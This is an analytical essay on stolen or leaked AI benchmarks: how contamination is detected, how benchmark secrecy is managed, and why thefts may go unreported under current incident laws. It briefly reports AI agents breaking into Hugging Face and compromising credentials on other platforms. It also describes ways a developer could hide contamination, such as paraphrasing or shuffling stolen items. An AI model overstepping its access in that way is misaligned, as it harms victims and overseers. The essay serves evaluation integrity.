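Canaries are more useful for protecting honest developers after a thief has posted a test online. Developers often rate web pages for quality and train only on the best. *Gaperon* (2025) compared four rating programs and found that the ones that made training more efficient also tended to rank benchmark questions higher. If a developer used one of these programs to keep only the top 5% of pages, a leaked question would be about 20 times as likely to appear in a batch of training data.

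### Fresh and generated questions

If the tester replaces the questions, memorised answers to the old ones no longer raise the score. In 2023, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Truong and colleagues cite this early result as a sign of memorisation.

Designers can get a steady supply of new questions by collecting work as people publish it. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RealMath, a benchmark that draws its questions from mathematics papers posted after the tested models' training data ends. But a new question may resemble an old one. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) notes that similar versions of several problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, were online before the contest.

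A program can also write new questions from a template. For the invented library task, it could vary the closing day and the size of the fine, and calculate the correct results. A model that had memorised the old answers would gain nothing from them. But a thief who stole the program could generate thousands of versions and train a model on them. That model would then handle any version of the library's Sunday error, but might be no better at other faults. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that such programs cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, because they mostly change the numbers.

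### First Proof and answers with a release date

Benchmark designers can make questions public from the start if they keep the answers secret for a short time. First Proof, a February 2026 paper by eleven mathematicians, contains ten questions from their own research. The mathematicians had solved each one in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or presented them in a talk. They posted the answers encrypted, then released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions.

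The mathematicians kept the decryption key private until then, whereas BrowseComp's publishers put theirs in public code. The answers would have been worth stealing for about a week.

A lab could still have cheated without stealing anything. Participants ran their own tests and nobody verified that the models had worked alone, so a lab could have hired a specialist for the week. The mathematicians had also tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but knew that Google would keep the text for three days and OpenAI for 30, so those two companies may have held some of the questions before anyone else.

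The organisers closed most of these gaps in the second batch, which Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran every test themselves, on rented machines that they shut down afterwards, and had the problems' authors run preliminary trials only on models available under zero data retention. About 30 mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available under zero retention, so the organisers left it out of the trials, but it was one of the four systems they then tested. OpenAI could therefore have kept the problems it received after testing began on 28 May, though they were public by 10 June.

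Such a short period of secrecy leaves little time for theft, but the organisers can use each batch only once, and its ten problems are too few to separate systems of similar ability. The problems may also soon be too easy. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third batch, in October, the best system solved nine of the ten problems and the systems together solved all ten. The next batch is due in January 2027.

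### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems has no answers to steal, only programs that check proposed solutions. One problem is to find a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. Nobody knows how to find one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate.

Other problems ask for a method that works for every positive integer, but the program can test it on only a few. A thief who had read the program could try to find answers for those alone. Epoch AI chooses integers too large for a computer search to succeed, but it warns that a program might still accept a solution that misses the point of the problem. A cheat would struggle to benefit from this for long, because Epoch AI intends to publish solutions and mathematicians could spot the flaw.

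Epoch AI removes a problem from its set of unsolved problems once somebody solves it, since later models could look up the answer. The set therefore can't produce a score for comparing models, and shows only how hard a problem AI has solved. Some problems may also have no solution. Epoch AI aimed for problems that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to have one, but many contributors were very unsure.

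Unsolved problems are also running out faster. The pilot set had 14 problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in one day, after giving its model about 4,000. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), about 234 of the 372 (63%) were full solutions, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

### Comparing stolen items with unseen ones

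A tester can also check a model's scores for signs of theft. In the earlier example, the thief has 250 of a benchmark's 300 items. If the tester divided the items at random and stored the other 50 elsewhere, a model that didn't benefit from the theft should do about equally well on both groups.

Luck will still produce small gaps. Their typical size is called the standard error, and it depends on the two scores and on the number of items in each group. If a model scores p₁ on n₁ stolen items and p₂ on n₂ unseen ones, the gap measured in standard errors is:

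z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If a model scores 70% on the 250 stolen items and 40% on the 50 others, the standard error of the gap is √(0.7 × 0.3/250 + 0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 7.5 percentage points, so the 30-point gap is about 4 standard errors. Only about one in 30,000 models trained without the stolen items would do that much better on them by chance.

If the model scores 50% on the stolen items and 40% on the rest, the standard error of the gap is about 7.6 points, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. About one in ten models trained without the stolen answers would show a gap that large by chance, so the tester couldn't reasonably accuse the developer, even though the theft has raised the model's overall score by about eight points.

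Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of unseen items. With 250 stolen items, the tester would need about 160 unseen ones for a ten-point gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for suspicion. Even then, a true ten-point gap would measure below the threshold about half the time by chance. A lab that used the stolen items only to pick whichever trial version happened to score highest on them would be even harder to catch.

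The same arithmetic makes it less reassuring that GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on FrontierMath's shared and withheld problems didn't differ significantly. Tier 4 has 28 shared and 20 withheld problems, so with scores near 40%, the gap would have had to reach about 29 percentage points to equal two standard errors.

The unseen items also have to stay unseen. If a thief copies them along with the rest, there is no gap in scores to measure, and testing a closed model on them sends them to its developer. Zhang and colleagues kept a small number of finished problems out of their benchmark in case the others leaked through the AI companies' servers.

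### Tests for contamination

That benchmark, GSM1k, shows what a tester can do when every item in the original test is already public. The original, GSM8k, was a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems to match it. Other people, asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, succeeded 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so a model's lower score on the new set was unlikely to mean that the set was harder.

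Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models with a larger drop also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The strongest models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because these models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. A comparison like this can't detect theft by a developer whose model could solve the problems anyway, but in that case the theft doesn't affect the score.

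*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark, using the order of the questions. Language models assign a probability to any piece of text. If the order of a benchmark's questions is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark should not consistently assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The researchers split the benchmark into blocks, shuffled the questions within each block many times, and compared the average probability of the shuffled versions with that of the original. If the original order is consistently more probable, the model was almost certainly trained on the benchmark file.

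To test the method, researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets. The method clearly detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, it became reliable when a set appeared about four times. The researchers also applied it to several open models and found little sign of contamination. But the method detects only word-for-word copies, and it requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A thief could defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

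In newer methods, designers plant evidence in a benchmark before anyone can steal it. In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea from the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. The benchmark's author adds decoy questions that contain an odd phrase, such as "Trust your intuition", and gives all the decoys with that phrase the same randomly chosen answer. A model trained on the file learns to give that answer whenever the phrase appears.

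With ten answer options, a model that was not trained on the test has a one-in-ten chance of favouring the planted answer for any one phrase. Using several phrases makes a false accusation very unlikely. With B phrases and K options, the chance that such a model matches at least t planted answers is the sum, from i = t to B, of C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With eight phrases and ten options, the chance of at least seven matches is about 0.00007%.

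The researchers trained five open models on marked versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks. All five then matched at least seven of the eight phrases, and no untrained model matched more than one. The planted answers worked less well on open-ended tasks, where one trained model matched only four of eight.

A careful thief could have a strong model solve the questions first, then discard any whose stolen answer looked wrong. Cheng and colleagues don't promise to catch everyone, but they argue that this extra step makes cheating more expensive. The method also can't catch a lab that uses the stolen test only to score trial versions of its model, because a model that doesn't train on the decoys doesn't learn the planted answers.

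Takashi Ishida and colleagues proposed a different trap in 2025. They write questions that have several correct answers and put only one of them, chosen at random, in the key. For example, a question could ask the model to calculate a library fine and then add either one or two cents. Even a perfect model would match the key only about half the time. On 300 such questions, a score of 60% would be about 3.5 standard errors above 50%, so the model would almost certainly have seen the key. But the method would miss a weak model that used the stolen key to raise its score from 20% to 45%, because its score would still be below 50%.

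Anand examined a simpler test, which gives a model the first part of a question and checks whether it can write the rest. In earlier work that Anand cites, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6% of the questions in a well-known mathematics set when given 60% of each one. Anand gave seven models the first 80% of questions from the 2026 AIME, and they completed 6.2% exactly, even though all seven were released before the contest. Many of the questions end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess. When given 60% or less of each question, the models completed none exactly.

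The test can also miss contamination. Models that DeepSeek built by further training Qwen2.5-Math models showed almost no sign of the memorised questions, though they may have kept some of the benefit of memorisation while losing the exact wording. Anand also cites a finding that a brief round of reinforcement learning can hide contamination from such tests. AI developers use reinforcement learning anyway, so a lab might hide the evidence without trying.

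If a test finds no contamination, that means little unless the auditor knows how much contamination the test could have found. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out that this depends on α × ρ × √m, where α is the share of items the model has seen, ρ measures how differently it behaves on those items, and m is the number of items the auditor checks. If ρ falls by half, the auditor needs four times as many items to detect the same share.

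A thief who has most of a benchmark can't reduce α much without giving up part of the gain, but can reduce ρ. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies each of 200 questions and answers. The trace was strongest when they used the exact text, about 30% weaker with paraphrases, and less than half as strong with the words scrambled. When they trained on the answers alone, they couldn't distinguish the model from a clean one. The experiment covered only one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that rewording stolen material would hide much of the evidence, and a lab could have another model do the rewording cheaply.

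Such audits have a poor record. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the right verdict. Closed models are even harder for outsiders to audit, because outsiders rarely have comparable questions that they know the model has or hasn't seen. Planted answers and unseen items seem more dependable to me, since the tester controls both and can calculate the risk of a false accusation in advance.

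### The cost of secrecy

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to steal, but it also makes errors in the test harder to correct. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI had quoted a score on the old version about 18 months earlier, and outsiders could inspect only twelve of that version's problems. SWE-bench Verified also had many faulty tasks, but its files were public, so anyone could audit them.

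Errors in an answer key lower the scores of models that answer correctly, but they can also help expose theft, because a model that repeats those particular errors probably didn't work out the answers itself. A tester who found errors could check old results for matches before correcting the key.

Truong and colleagues want benchmarks to keep their content private and make their design public, as the SAT, the American college admissions test, does. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret but publishes its methods and detailed results. Truong and colleagues are less comfortable with Scale AI's private benchmarks, because the company also sells training data to the developers whose models it ranks.

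Some argue that hiding any part of a test invites bias and favours insiders, and that testers should instead deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. Publishing the whole test would make theft pointless, but it would also let every developer train on it.

Publishing the design wouldn't have exposed the errors in FrontierMath, because they were in the problems, which the proposal keeps private. Someone independent would have had to read a small sample of the problems. Since 42% of them had errors, a mathematician who checked 20 at random would have found about eight faulty ones on average. The tester would have had to trust one more person with only those 20 problems.

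A tester can also publish a benchmark once it has served its purpose. First Proof releases its problems, solutions and referees' reports soon after each round of testing. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models scored 95% on it. Outsiders can then find mistakes in the benchmark, though only after people have relied on the scores.

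## What the lack of reported thefts shows

Nobody has publicly established that a rival lab or a government stole tests from an AI company or an evaluator. This would be strong evidence against theft if such thefts usually became public, as the fourth premise assumes. For that to happen, the victim would have to notice the intrusion, find out which files the intruder copied, identify the intruder and publish what it knew. A theft could stay hidden if the victim failed at any of these steps, and the laws on AI incidents don't require victims to report stolen test questions.

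### Noticing the intrusion

Mandiant, a security business owned by Google, investigates break-ins for other organisations. In the cases it investigated in 2025, intruders had been inside the network for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The median was 122 days for espionage and the same for North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and so work as insiders.

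These figures leave out undetected intrusions, so they probably understate how long a skilled thief can stay hidden. In 48% of cases, the organisation first learned of the intrusion from someone outside it. METR likewise learned from a tip-off in May that hackers were targeting it.

Outsiders are most likely to notice a theft when the thief sells the data or runs up charges on a stolen key. A lab that privately trained a model on stolen questions would do neither. Test files are also small, so copying them would be quick. An alarm that went off after a day would be fast compared with detection in Mandiant's cases, but far too late to stop the theft.

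### Finding out what the intruder took

A victim reconstructs a theft from its logs, which many organisations keep for only 90 days. If a spy had been inside for 122 days, the logs for the first month would be gone. Kutscher also describes BRICKSTORM, malware that spies install on network equipment where ordinary security software can't run. It has stayed undetected for nearly 400 days, so a victim with 90 days of logs would have no record of the first ten months. The victim might know that an intruder had reached the server holding its tests but never learn whether the intruder had opened them.

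Even good records can take time to interpret. Hugging Face recovered unusually full logs of the July break-in but still had to revise its account. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the detailed reconstruction came eleven days after the first notice, and that later edits corrected how long the attack had lasted and what the datasets were. OpenAI also found more over time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

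### Identifying the thief

Employees who copy files often use their own accounts, while hackers work through stolen logins and rented servers. This helps explain why the best-known trade-secret cases involve employees. Criminals have also begun to specialise, with one group breaking in and another using the access. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a lab or a government bought access this way, investigators might identify only the criminals who sold it.

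The company running the intruding agents contacted Hugging Face and compared evidence with it, an advantage most victims lack. A rival lab that had ordered a theft would not do that.

After an intruder got into OpenAI's internal forum in 2023, the company's executives didn't inform federal law enforcement, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The executives believed the intruder was a private individual, but the agencies most likely to recognise a government's hackers had no chance to check that at the time.

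### Deciding whether to publish

OpenAI kept that intrusion from the public for 15 months after telling its staff, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. A lab that followed the same reasoning would keep most thefts of test questions secret.

An evaluator has stronger reasons both to disclose an incident and to keep it quiet. Readers rely on its scores and need to know if someone has compromised a test, but developers may stop trusting an evaluator that admits to losing data. METR published its two incidents, the first about five months after it happened. It showed the post to several AI companies beforehand and made minor changes to the wording.

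Other organisations can also delay an announcement. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had timed its post so that it and some of the other parties could finish their disclosure processes. The theft of a test could involve its author, an evaluator, a hosting company and several developers, and any of them might ask the others to wait.

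### What the law makes victims report

None of the main laws on AI incidents requires a report when someone copies test items and does nothing else.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury;
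- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. The July break-in might fit the last category, but only because of how OpenAI's models behaved, regardless of which files they took. The duty to report also applies only to companies that train frontier models, so it doesn't cover contractors such as Mercor or evaluators such as Epoch AI. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

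New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It also keeps the reports confidential. The first anonymised summary is due in 2028, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. Recital 115 ties this duty to incidents caused by the development or use of a model, which doesn't include someone breaking into a server and copying an answer key.

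Developers can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. It gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their own model helped cause it. A company whose agents broke into Hugging Face would probably have to report the breach under the code, but Hugging Face, as the victim, would not. The code also defines theft of model weights to include "associated assets of a model", without saying what those are. A lawyer could argue that they include a developer's internal tests, but the argument would be weak.

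Another part of the code comes closer to covering stolen tests. Developers must update the safety report they give the AI Office if developments "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations", meaning the results no longer indicate how the model behaves in real use. If a thief posted a biological weapons test online and its questions got into a developer's training data, the developer would probably have to update its report. The AI Office would see the update, but the public might get only a summary.

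California's law could also expose the thief. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A lab might violate this rule if it trained a model on a stolen biological weapons test and then presented the score as evidence of safety. The law protects employees who work on such risks if they report a violation to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Someone on the lab's safety team could therefore report the theft with legal protection, but probably not if the lab had stolen only a mathematics benchmark.

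General breach laws mostly protect personal information. Agent Liability EU notes that European data protection law sets a 72-hour standard for notifying regulators of personal data breaches. Mercor wrote to its contractors because the intruder might have taken information about them, and it would not have sent such a letter if the intruder had taken only rubrics. American securities regulators adopted a rule in 2023 that gives listed companies four business days to disclose an incident once they judge it material to investors. A few hundred stolen questions would rarely be material to Google or Meta, and the rule doesn't cover METR, Epoch AI or Mercor because they aren't listed.

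Contracts may require more disclosure than the law does. Mercor, for instance, briefed its customers on what the intruder had taken from them, but did so privately.

### How much the silence should lower an estimate

How strongly the lack of reports counts as evidence against theft depends on how often a theft would become public. Suppose someone who hasn't yet considered the lack of reports puts the chance that a rival lab or a government has stolen a secret test at 30%. Suppose also that victims notice 40% of such thefts and publicly report half of those. The public would then hear of 20% of thefts.

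In 100 hypothetical worlds that fit these numbers, a theft has happened in 30, and in 24 of those the public hears nothing. The public also hears nothing in the 70 worlds without a theft. So 24 of the 94 worlds with no reported theft have had one, and the lack of reports lowers the estimated chance of a theft only from 30% to about 26%.

If 80% of thefts became public, only 6 of the 30 would stay hidden. There would be 76 silent worlds, and the estimate would fall to 6 in 76, or about 8%. In general, with p as the starting estimate and d as the chance that a theft becomes public:

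P(theft, given silence) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The 20% figure may be too high, because it assumes that a victim who notices an intrusion always learns what was taken and by whom. Suppose victims who notice a theft learn what was copied in 60% of cases, identify the thief in 30% of those, and publish their findings in half of the remaining cases. The chance that a theft leads to a public accusation against the right lab or government would be 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3.6%. The lack of such accusations would then lower the estimate only from 30% to about 29%.

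The lack of reported thefts is much stronger evidence against frequent theft than against a few thefts. If each theft independently had a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about a third for five thefts but only about 1% for twenty.

For thefts by a rival lab or a spy, 20% is a more realistic estimate than 80% of the share that become public. Victims disclosed all the known incidents of 2026 within months, but nobody can count the incidents that victims kept secret. Several of the known intruders were also unusually easy to notice, because they advertised stolen data, ran up heavy usage or left extensive logs. A rival lab or a spy would have good reason to behave more like the intruder at OpenAI in 2023, who never publicly asked for anything.

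Court records can't show what share of trade-secret thefts comes to light, because they contain only those that an owner noticed, traced to someone and chose to pursue or report. It may also be too early to expect news of recent thefts. If a theft took as long to become public as the 2023 intrusion did, anything stolen since September 2025 would still be secret in early December 2026.

### Four explanations for the silence

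There may be no reported thefts because few people want the tests, because the holders protect them well, because thefts have gone unseen, or because labs get what they need through authorised access. All four explanations predict silence, but they differ in what else we should see:

| Explanation | Attacks aimed at test files | Test content in models |
|---|---|---|
| Little demand | Rare, even where security is weak | Nothing that the holder kept secret |
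| Good protection | Common, but nearly all fail | Nothing that the holder kept secret |
| Unseen theft | Some fail and some succeed | Sometimes answers that the holder never shared |
| Authorised access is enough | Rare from labs with access, more common from labs without it | Material the developer received, but no answers it didn't |

Good protection is the least convincing of the four as a general explanation. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes strong controls, including encryption that lets only approved computers open certain sensitive files, and rules that flag unauthorised access to data. Even so, METR had a near miss in May, and intruders got into Mercor and Hugging Face. Good protection might still explain why no thefts have been reported from the best-defended holders, but they would then have turned away many attackers looking for tests, and they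 have published little about such attempts.

Low demand better explains the behaviour of criminals, who steal what they can sell. If labs were paying well for stolen tests, some gangs would probably be hunting for them, but no publicly known human attacker has clearly done so. But a government's hackers don't need a market, and a lab that used its own staff or agents to steal tests wouldn't create one.

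OpenAI would have had little reason to steal FrontierMath because it had authorised access, but not every lab has such access. Developers of models with public weights, many of them Chinese, may never receive even the questions, so they have more to gain from theft. CAISI's results give some evidence that DeepSeek, at least, had not stolen the unpublished PortBench. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored far below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on that test, and training on a stolen copy should have narrowed the gap.

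Undetected theft is hard to rule out, because a model wouldn't memorise any answers if its lab used stolen tests only to choose between versions of it. Training on the tests might leave a trace that authorised access couldn't explain. Suppose the old FrontierMath answer key contained a distinctive error in a problem whose solution OpenAI never received. If an OpenAI model repeated that error, ordinary testing wouldn't explain it, but Epoch AI would still have to rule out an accidental leak before calling it theft.
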